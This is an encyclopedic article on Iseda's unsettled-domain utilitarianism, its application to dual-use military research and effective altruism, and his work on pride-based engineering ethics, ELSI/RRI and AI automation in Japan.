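Iseda has written about war and weapons for two decades. Kyoto University lists a 2006 paper on utilitarian thinking in the ethics of war, a July 2025 talk titled "From just war to just military research and just dual use", and an April 2026 talk on dual use (research with both civilian and military applications) and the image of an ethical researcher. He also wrote a 2022 chapter on utilitarianism and military research. The following example applies his theory to the subject but is not his.

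A defence ministry offers a university team money to develop small drones that can find people under rubble. Soldiers could use the same software to find people to shoot.

1. The team asks whether a shared rule decides the matter. If the ministry wanted a weapon for use against civilians, the rule against killing innocent people would decide it, and the team would have to refuse whatever the benefits.
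2. Here two rules clash. People should help those in danger, but they shouldn't contribute to wrongful killing.
3. The team looks for an accepted ranking. Most people would rank killing someone as worse than failing to save someone, but they have no settled view about writing software that a stranger may misuse years later. The case is unsettled.
4. The team compares the options, using lives as a rough measure of welfare. If it accepts and the ministry keeps the software secret, the drones will save an estimated 5 lives and cost 15. If it accepts on condition that rescue services get the software too, they will save 30 and cost 15. If it declines, the figures are zero. The team should accept with the condition. Had the estimated cost been 40 lives, it should have declined.
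5. The settled rules still limit how the team does the work. It can't test the drones on people who haven't agreed to take part, even if that would speed things up.

The third step is the most open to dispute. The Science Council of Japan, which represents the country's scientists, declared in 1950 and again in 1967 that they would not do research for war, and reaffirmed both statements in 2017. A member of the team could argue that a rule against military research already exists, so the calculation should never have begun. Whether the great majority shares that rule is a factual question, and the answer may depend on whether the "moral community" is Japanese scientists, Japanese citizens or everyone the drones might affect. The description of the work also matters, because "helping to kill" sounds like something a rule already forbids, while "writing navigation software" doesn't.

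### Objections

Iseda anticipated some of the objections. According to Yahata, he considers whether his theory gives up utilitarianism's value as a tool of social reform, where the border between the domains lies, and whether the theory leads to cultural relativism. The objection about reform is serious because, in a society where most people accepted slavery, the rules permitting it would seem to belong to the settled domain.

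A reformer can reply, as in the argument from marginal cases, by showing that a rule clashes with other majority beliefs, such as that harming innocent people is wrong and that double standards are wrong. The clash would move slavery, or meat-eating, into the unsettled domain. But if any good philosophical argument can unsettle a rule, few rules will stay settled, and the theory becomes much more like Hare's. If a clash counts only when most people already recognise it, reformers have to wait for public opinion to change.

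Nobutsugu Kanzaki's 2014 review of the 2012 book raises further problems, one of which concerns the definition of the unsettled domain. If critical thinking may only settle clashes between rules, it can't help where no rule exists, so there seem to be three domains, not two. Kanzaki sees a possible answer: compare the available options directly, without making a rule. He notes that a later chapter describes the theory this way, which seems to resolve the problem.

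Kanzaki's main objection is harder to meet. Iseda gives up defending utilitarianism in the settled domain because its conclusions there can be so unpleasant, and Kanzaki asks why anyone should trust it elsewhere. He compares Iseda to someone who admits that his compass often points the wrong way in places he has a map for, but recommends it for places without a map because it always points somewhere. Kanzaki argues that a procedure that always produces a result doesn't necessarily produce a justified answer.

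A defender of Iseda could say that utilitarian reasoning gives its worst results when it recommends sacrificing someone whom a firm rule protects, and that Iseda keeps those rules in force. The defender could add that almost every ethical theory gives welfare some weight, so it is reasonable to consider welfare when other considerations don't settle a case. This reply supports giving welfare some weight in unsettled cases, but it doesn't show that welfare alone should decide them, since fairness might matter too.

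Kanzaki also complains that Iseda never explains why utilitarianism should be the starting point. Iseda concedes in the book that he isn't trying to convert non-utilitarians. He wants them to judge an ethical theory by whether people can use it to justify a practical conclusion, and he thinks such a justification is unlikely to work while several rival theories are under consideration. He imagines environmental scientists telling philosophers to just pick a theory. Kanzaki, who had spent two years on a large environmental research project, doubts that scientists talk like this. He found that their ethical concerns were often sincere and tied to particular cases, and he worries that a philosopher who expects a demand for quick answers will miss these concerns. He admits that his only evidence was from pilot interviews.

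### Effective altruism

Effective altruism is the project and movement of using evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible with given resources. Of the papers and reviews that Kyoto University lists for Iseda, one mentions effective altruism in its title. This invited review of *The Buddhist and the Ethicist*, by Peter Singer and Shih Chao-Hwei, appeared in March 2025 in the journal of the Japanese Society for British Philosophy. According to Australian Book Review's *Pain and suffering*, Shih is a Taiwanese Buddhist nun who founded an animal welfare organisation. The book is a series of dialogues on subjects that include animal welfare, gender equality and the death penalty, according to Text Publishing's *The Buddhist and the Ethicist* (2024).

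Iseda has long been interested in Singer and published a piece on the first two chapters of Singer's *Practical Ethics* in 1994. None of this shows that he supports or opposes effective altruism. A reviewer's verdict can't be inferred from the title of a review, and no other statement by him on the movement or on longtermism has turned up.

Two other Japanese philosophers, Masashi Takeshita and Hayate Shimizu, argue in *効果的利他主義は道徳的義務なのか?* ("Is Effective Altruism a Moral Duty?", 2024) that effective altruism is a moral duty in some circumstances, and that one needn't be a utilitarian to think so. The paper cites a 2019 survey of 1,360 people in the movement, in which 66.9 percent chose utilitarianism and 3.2 percent chose deontology, the view that some duties hold regardless of consequences.

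Takeshita and Shimizu start with the form of consequentialism closest to effective altruism, on which the right act is the one expected to produce the most welfare, counting everyone equally. Even this theory doesn't always favour effective altruism, because someone who stops to weigh the evidence while a child drowns does worse than someone who jumps in. The theory also sets no limit on how much a person must give. They therefore take the amount of money or time given as fixed, and consider only situations in which looking for evidence and reasoning carefully can be expected to do far more good, their main examples being the choice of a charity and the choice of a career. They conclude that acting as an effective altruist is a duty within those limits.

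They then change one feature of the theory at a time. Some consequentialists require only a good enough result. They argue that on the most plausible version of this view, one must still choose the better of two acts that require the same sacrifice.

Favouring one's family and friends causes more trouble. The paper examines a theory on which an act is wrong only if some other act scores higher on all four measures, some of which give extra weight to people close to the agent. In one example, an act scores 100 when everyone counts equally and 40 with the extra weight. A second scores 60 and 55, and a third 70 and 45. No act scores higher than another on both measures, so all three are permissible, including the third, which is best on neither. Takeshita and Shimizu reply that the first act will score highest on every measure if distant people get enough weight. That is true, but someone who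 favours family and friends may refuse to give strangers that much weight.

Their Kantian argument starts from the duty to promote other people's happiness. They argue that fulfilling this duty takes an impartial standpoint and careful reasoning that doesn't depend on intuition or emotion, and that effective altruists ask for the same things. A Kantian could object that Kant treated helping others as an "imperfect" duty, which leaves people some freedom over whom to help and how much. If that freedom covers the choice of charity, a donor who picks a less effective charity has done nothing wrong.

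### Giving to distant strangers

Iseda's theory has consequences for the duty to give, though he may not accept the ones drawn here. Most people believe that anyone who can easily save a drowning child must do so. Most also believe that giving large sums to strangers abroad is generous but optional. If both beliefs are firm and don't conflict, both belong to the settled domain under his theory, and utilitarian reasoning can't make such giving a duty.

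Singer argued in 1972 that they do clash, because distance makes no moral difference to whether we should save a life. Universalizability, the rule that like cases need like judgments, would then require anyone who accepts his argument to treat near and distant cases alike. Many people who hear the argument remain sure that they needn't give so much that they become poor, so that belief will probably stay settled. But they may be less sure that it is acceptable to give nothing.

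Few people, however, have a firm intuition about where to give, such as whether to fund malaria nets or vitamin supplements. According to Takeshita and Shimizu, one organisation that Singer founded recommends that someone earning 5 million yen a year give 1 percent, or 50,000 yen. Suppose a donor has set that sum aside and has promised none of it to a relative or a local school. On Iseda's theory, the choice between charities is largely unsettled, so the donor should give the money where it will do the most good. Iseda would thus reach nearly the same conclusion as Takeshita and Shimizu, who also argue about how to use a fixed sum, not how large it should be.

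His theory might suit longtermists, who give great moral weight to the effects of our actions on the far future, even better. People have few firm rules about what they owe to those who will live in a thousand years, so much of the subject would be open to utilitarian reasoning. Because so many people may live in the future, that reasoning could recommend very large sacrifices today. Settled rules would block some of these, such as those that involve breaking promises or harming innocent people. Kanzaki's objection applies especially strongly to the rest, because people have few intuitions about the far future that could reveal a mistake.

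## Engineering ethics, AI and automation

Engineering ethics (技術者倫理, 工学倫理) is the study and teaching of engineers' professional responsibilities. Iseda has written on the subject since 2001, and Kyoto University lists him as teaching it to engineering students in the 2023 and 2024 academic years. Engineers can learn from a moral theory which option is right but still have little reason to choose it when it costs money and nobody is checking. Iseda's main proposal in the field is meant to address this problem.

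### How the subject reached Japan

Engineering ethics took shape in the United States in the 1970s. Kanemitsu (2022), in *科学技術の哲学と倫理* ("The Philosophy and Ethics of Technology"), traces it to public concern about accidents and pollution, and to criticism of technology during the Vietnam War. In the late 1970s, engineers and philosophers ran federally funded joint projects. From the mid-1980s, ABET, the body that accredits American engineering degrees, required programmes to show that they addressed ethics. Its criteria for 2001 named ethics explicitly.

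In July 1996 Heinz Luegenbiehl, an American-trained philosopher then visiting the Kanazawa Institute of Technology, lectured on American teaching methods to the Engineering Academy of Japan. The pressure to adopt them came from the globalisation of engineering work. Countries were starting to recognise one another's engineering qualifications, so Japanese degrees had to meet standards that foreign bodies would accept. In November 1999 Japan set up its own accreditation body, the Japan Accreditation Board for Engineering Education (JABEE), whose criteria included engineering ethics. Departments that wanted accreditation needed ethics courses, teachers and textbooks.

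Iseda edited one of the textbooks, 誇り高い技術者になろう ("Let Us Be Engineers with Pride"), with Kotaro Kuroda and Kazuhisa Todayama. It came out in April 2004, with a second edition in July 2012. For the first edition, Iseda wrote the sections on engineering as a profession and on companies and engineers that attend to society's needs. He also contributed to a 2015 textbook designed around the JABEE criteria, where his topics included data fabrication, the engineer's responsibility within an organisation, and the "objective" assessment of risk.

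Fujiki and Sugihara (2010), in *工学倫理の教科書の変遷* ("On the Transition of the Textbooks of Engineering Ethics"), compare American and Japanese textbooks and find no agreed view of what an engineer is. American authors were putting even more weight on professionalism and less on the lone individual. Japanese authors, though heavily influenced by the American books, disagreed about both. Fujiki and Sugihara trace this disagreement to the old question of how Japan should adopt the concept of a profession.

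### Pride and the contract with society

In American usage, a profession is an occupation, such as medicine or law, with an organised body that sets standards, controls entry and disciplines members. Two theories explain why members have special duties. On the "social contract" view, they owe the public something in return for the privileges society gives the profession, such as income, status and the right to govern itself. On the "membership requirement" view, they accept the duties by joining, as a chess player accepts a tournament's rules by entering it.

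In *How Should We Foster Professional Integrity of Engineers in Japan* (2008), Iseda argues, citing empirical data, that Japanese engineering students will not be persuaded by theories that appeal to a debt to society for professional privileges or to membership in a profession. By his account, an engineering profession in this sense did not exist in Japan ten years earlier and was still underdeveloped. Japan had many engineers, but they had no special privileges, high income or high status, so students would be asked to repay society for benefits they had never received. The appeal to membership also fails if students see themselves as joining only a company.

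In *Ethical Autonomy and Engineering in a Cross-Cultural Context*, Luegenbiehl raises a different doubt about exporting the American model. American scholars tend to assume that engineers need individual autonomy, because responsible engineers must sometimes defy an employer or blow the whistle, but some cultures do not regard such autonomy as a virtue. Iseda has also worked on this problem, in articles from 2008 and 2014 about two Japanese words pronounced *jiritsu*, one meaning autonomy (自律) and the other independence (自立).

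Iseda's alternative is pride, which is its own reward. Most other rewards for good work come from people who may not notice it or may decline to pay for it, so the right kind of pride gives an engineer a motive to do excellent work even when society offers nothing for it. Iseda wants teachers to foster pride in the importance of engineers' services to society. An engineer who is proud of a water filter because it keeps a town healthy has a reason to test it properly, which pride in its clever design alone may not provide.

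The proposal draws partly on virtue ethics, which starts from good character rather than rules or consequences. In December 2005 Iseda gave a talk on how "Williams-like integrity" could contribute to professional integrity. Bernard Williams, the critic of Hare's two-level theory, thought that people's integrity depends on acting from commitments they identify with. An engineer who refuses to sign a false test report because "I don't do that sort of work" is acting from such a commitment.

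Pride and contract can conflict less than treating them as rivals suggests, because a contract explains why the public may demand safe bridges, while pride explains why a particular engineer would bother to check the bolts again. If the engineer stops caring, the public can still complain on the basis of the contract, but not on the basis of pride. I think Iseda's argument is therefore stronger as an account of motivation than as a replacement for the contract, and his abstract presents the problem as one of motivation.

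Pride-based teaching could lead professionals to look down on everyone else. Iseda led a research project on this approach from 2005 to 2007, and the project summary in KAKEN, a database of publicly funded research in Japan, discusses whether it breeds an undesirable elitism. The team concluded that nobody could answer this without studying the psychology and sociology of how occupations become professions, which leaves teachers without much guidance for now.

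Pride can also work against honesty, because someone who is very proud of a spotless record has a strong reason to hide the first mistake. Iseda could reply that an engineer who is proud of serving the public would see concealment as a betrayal of that service. Which kind of pride students develop is an empirical question.

The objection I find hardest to answer is that this is unfair to engineers. If they do excellent work for no reward beyond their own satisfaction, employers and the public get that work cheaply. A defender of the contract would say that if society depends on engineers, it should give them the status and protection they lack. Teaching engineers to do without these could make society less likely to provide them.

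Kanemitsu describes a more general criticism of engineering ethics, that it concentrates on the individual engineer and neglects how technology affects society and who decides which technologies to build. In the French case, Christelle Didier has pointed out that customers, business leaders, politicians and voters also shape technology. Pride alone does little to address this, since a proud engineer may have no say over what the company makes. But Iseda has also written about organisations, including a 2003 paper on collective responsibility and the company as a person, and a 2007 paper on groupthink.

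### Teaching the Ford Pinto case

Teachers of engineering ethics rely heavily on disasters, and the Ford Pinto case is among the most famous. In the usual version, Ford knew in the early 1970s that this small car's fuel tank could rupture and catch fire when another car hit it from behind. A fix would have cost $11 per vehicle, or about $137 million for 12.5 million vehicles. Ford's analysts compared this with the losses they expected without the fix, which they put at 180 deaths at $200,000 each, 180 serious burns at $67,000 each and 2,100 burnt vehicles at $700 each, for a total of about $49.5 million. In this account, Ford therefore decided to accept the deaths and injuries and not make the fix.

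The figures are real, but much of the story told about them is wrong. In 1991 the legal scholar Gary Schwartz pointed out that Ford had prepared the analysis for the federal road safety regulator. The analysis concerned fuel leaks in rollovers, not rear-end collisions, and covered cars and light trucks sold across the United States. The value of $200,000 per life came from the regulator.

In July 2016 Iseda gave a talk at the Nagoya Institute of Technology on how to teach the Ford Pinto case. Its subtitle described a conflict between an accurate account and useful teaching material. That November he published a 36-page paper with the same main title, which he translates as "How should we teach the Ford Pinto affair", in the journal *Gijutsu Rinri Kenkyu*. The titles describe the dilemma but not his solution, so what follows is not his.

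The false version is useful because it is simple enough for students to see at once that something has gone wrong when a company weighs burnt customers against an $11 part. The accurate version is less clear-cut, since regulators have to decide how much safety is worth paying for, and some do so by putting a price on a life. But it is awkward for a teacher to knowingly tell the false version in a course on professional honesty.

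Kanemitsu's distinction between two teaching methods may help. In a case *study*, students analyse a past event to learn what caused it and how to prevent a repeat, so errors of fact ruin the exercise. In the case *method*, students practise deciding what to do in an open-ended situation, and an invented one works well. A teacher could use the simple story for the case method, provided the car has a made-up name. Iseda has since published two papers on how fiction can make claims backed by reasons, though their titles don't mention the Pinto.

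### ELSI and RRI

Engineering ethics is mainly about what engineers should do. A second approach, which includes work on ethical, legal and social issues (ELSI) and "responsible research and innovation" (RRI), brings outsiders into the development of a technology. Jinno (2024), in *ELSIの基本理解* ("A Basic Understanding of ELSI"), explains that researchers need to think about such issues when development begins, because it may be too late once a product is in use. Jinno wants specialists from different fields to work around a shared "table", so that ethical and social thinking can inform a legal question, for example.

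The approach began as a condition on funding. In 1988 James Watson, who led the American human genome effort, proposed spending 3 to 5 percent of its research budget on the ethical, legal and social implications. One fear was that insurers and employers would use genetic information against people at high risk of disease. An article in 理大 科学フォーラム (2024), a magazine of the Tokyo University of Science, describes how RRI went further by bringing the public's values into research itself, and notes that both frameworks still look like something funders impose on researchers. Efforts to get researchers to take up the work willingly proceed by trial and error.

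Iseda has approached this problem of motivation from the philosopher's side. On 25 December 2022 he spoke at a Kyoto University symposium on the "close yet distant relationship" between ethics and ELSI. In October 2023 he gave a talk to the Kansai Ethics Society on whether it is good to try to make ethics useful for ELSI and RRI. An article with nearly the same title, 倫理学をELSI/RRIに役立てようとするのはよいことか, appeared in the society's journal in July 2024, though the title does not show how he answers the question. The question is striking coming from him, because he designed unsettled-domain utilitarianism for practical use and published a paper in 2002 on whether ethical theory can contribute to environmental science.

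There are reasons to hesitate, whether or not Iseda shares them. An ethicist whose salary comes from a technology's budget may find it hard to conclude that nobody should build it. A project team also wants an answer by a deadline, but a philosopher may need to question how the team has framed the problem.

Practitioners can point to work that would not happen otherwise. Ibuki (2024), in *ELSI研究に関わるということについて* ("On Being Involved in ELSI Research"), describes a study of nursing robots with specialists in nursing and medical ethics. The team asked whether anyone could build into a robot or an AI system four ideas that nurses regard as central to their job: advocacy, accountability, cooperation and caring. This question is more useful than whether robots will replace nurses, because a hospital might give some parts of the job to robots and leave others to nurses.

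In December 2024 Tadashi Kobayashi, who heads a Japanese public research centre on science and society, told the Japan Federation of Engineering Societies that what people *can* do is growing explosively, but they still have to work out what they may, must and must not do, and who decides. One of his examples was an AI system that identifies autistic children from photographs of their faces. An engineer can measure the system's accuracy, but that doesn't settle whether a school should be allowed to use it.

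The most searching defence comes from an ELSI researcher who shares the sceptics' worry. Nagato (2024), in *ELSIの「E」の不安定さ，困難さ，重要さ* ("The Instability, Difficulty and Importance of the 'E' in ELSI"), argues that the ethical part of ELSI tends to be absorbed into the legal and social parts. When a chatbot insults people, the company treats the insults as a threat to its reputation if users reject the chatbot, and as a legal matter if a regulator may intervene. Some companies also talk about ethics to prevent binding laws, a practice that Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher who served on the European Union's expert group on AI, calls "ethics washing".

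Nagato responds that ethics concerns ideals, and that a compromise makes sense only if people know which ideal they are compromising. Many organisations now have AI principles and are working out how to apply them. In Nagato's view, an engineer who follows a principle only because it is on a list has already begun to move away from ethics. People have to work out their ideals for themselves, which is slow and demanding.

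Nagato offers some evidence that people in industry are willing to try. Nagato observed an IT company drafting its ethical principles and found that engineers and managers often saw conflicts between ethical aims, such as when a product would make many people happy but leave a minority feeling excluded. When a 2021 survey asked 1,000 people who worked with data in business which non-technical issues their work raised, they chose ethical questions most often. In the same study, 55.2 percent said "ethics" meant something to aim for as far as possible, while 44.8 percent said it meant something one must absolutely observe.

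Nagato's engineer, like Iseda's proud engineer, acts well without being forced to by laws or angry customers. If Iseda is right that pride can motivate engineers to act this way, it might help with the problem that ELSI's funders have not solved.

### Iseda's record on AI and robots

Four items in Iseda's record deal directly with AI or robots, apart from his 2003 chapter on neural networks. No text, slides or report of the three talks has turned up.

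- **13 September 2003.** An invited talk, "Robots from the Viewpoint of Science and Technology Studies" (科学技術論の視点から見たロボット), at a symposium on robots and literature held by a regional branch of the Association for Modern Japanese Literature.
- **28 October 2013.** A lecture, "Pride and Contract: Two Ways of Understanding Engineering Ethics" (誇りと契約), in a session on robotics and ethics for a research programme on engineering and the brain.
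- **October 2017.** A published conversation with Tatsuhiro Kamisato and Hiroaki Kitano, "How Will AI Change Humanity?" (AIによって人類はどのように変化するのか), in a book on the frontiers of science and technology.
- **26 December 2022.** A talk, "AI and Automation Considered from the History and Philosophy of Engineering Ethics" (技術者倫理の歴史と哲学から考える AI・自動化), at an event of the Engineering Academy of Japan's Kansai branch on the light and shadow that AI and automation bring to society.

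The 2013 and 2022 titles show that Iseda applied engineering ethics to these subjects, and the 2013 title shows that he presented the ideas of pride and contract to people working on robots. The titles don't show what he concluded about either technology.

Two research projects listed on his university page also touch on AI. One, which Keita Sugihara led from 2016 to 2019, applied a method of technology assessment to self-driving cars. Iseda led the other, a 2018–2021 study of the scientific realism debate, which is about whether successful theories truly describe things nobody can observe. The project's keywords include deep learning. The project page doesn't explain the connection, but a deep learning system can predict very well without providing a theory that a realist could claim is true.

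Newton Press credits Iseda as supervising editor of several popular books, two of which have AI in their title or subtitle. The first, published in August 2023, is about philosophical thinking for living in the age of AI. The second, AI時代の哲学 ("Philosophy in the Age of AI"), came out in January 2026. A supervising editor checks a book others have written, so neither is a statement of his own views. None of the publications or talks Kyoto University lists for him has a title about generative AI, AI regulation, alignment or extinction risk.

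The Engineering Academy of Japan (2025) has since taken up generative AI in a project on the future of engineering ethics, which included a symposium on the subject in December 2023. Iseda was not a listed speaker. The project's members think the existing codes of conduct can't keep up with technologies such as generative AI. They want to move from a human-centred engineering ethics to a nature-centred one based on empathy with the whole ecosystem. Like Iseda, they are looking for a motive that a code cannot provide. But empathy with an ecosystem doesn't help an engineer much in deciding how carefully to test a language model, whereas pride in one's services at least concerns the engineer's own work.

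### Pride in automated work

The following example, which is not Iseda's, shows how his approach might apply to automation. A company inspects bridges that develop 1,000 dangerous cracks a year. Its human inspectors find 950 of them, which meets the legal standard. A new AI system finds 980, and the company plans to dismiss the inspectors. An engineer then discovers that the inspectors would have caught 15 of the 20 cracks the system misses, so using both would find 995.

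If the contract with society requires only legal compliance, the company has done more than enough. A stricter reading, on which engineers must put public safety first, would favour using both. Either way, someone had to look closely at those 20 cracks even though the system already exceeded the standard and nobody had asked them to. Iseda expects pride to motivate this kind of unrewarded effort.

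Automation may also wear away that pride, though engineers would still have a duty to the public without it. After ten years of approving the system's results, the engineer may no longer be able to recognise the 15 cracks, and it is hard to take pride in work one neither does nor understands. Engineers could instead take pride in supervising the system well, but only if the company gives them the time and authority to overrule it.

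The 2008 argument also depends on facts about Japanese engineers that don't hold for everyone who builds AI. Researchers at the leading AI companies have high incomes and a good deal of prestige, so the public can more plausibly ask for something in return. But they need no licence, and no professional body can stop them from practising. The contract view may therefore explain their obligations to the public better than it explains who could enforce those obligations.
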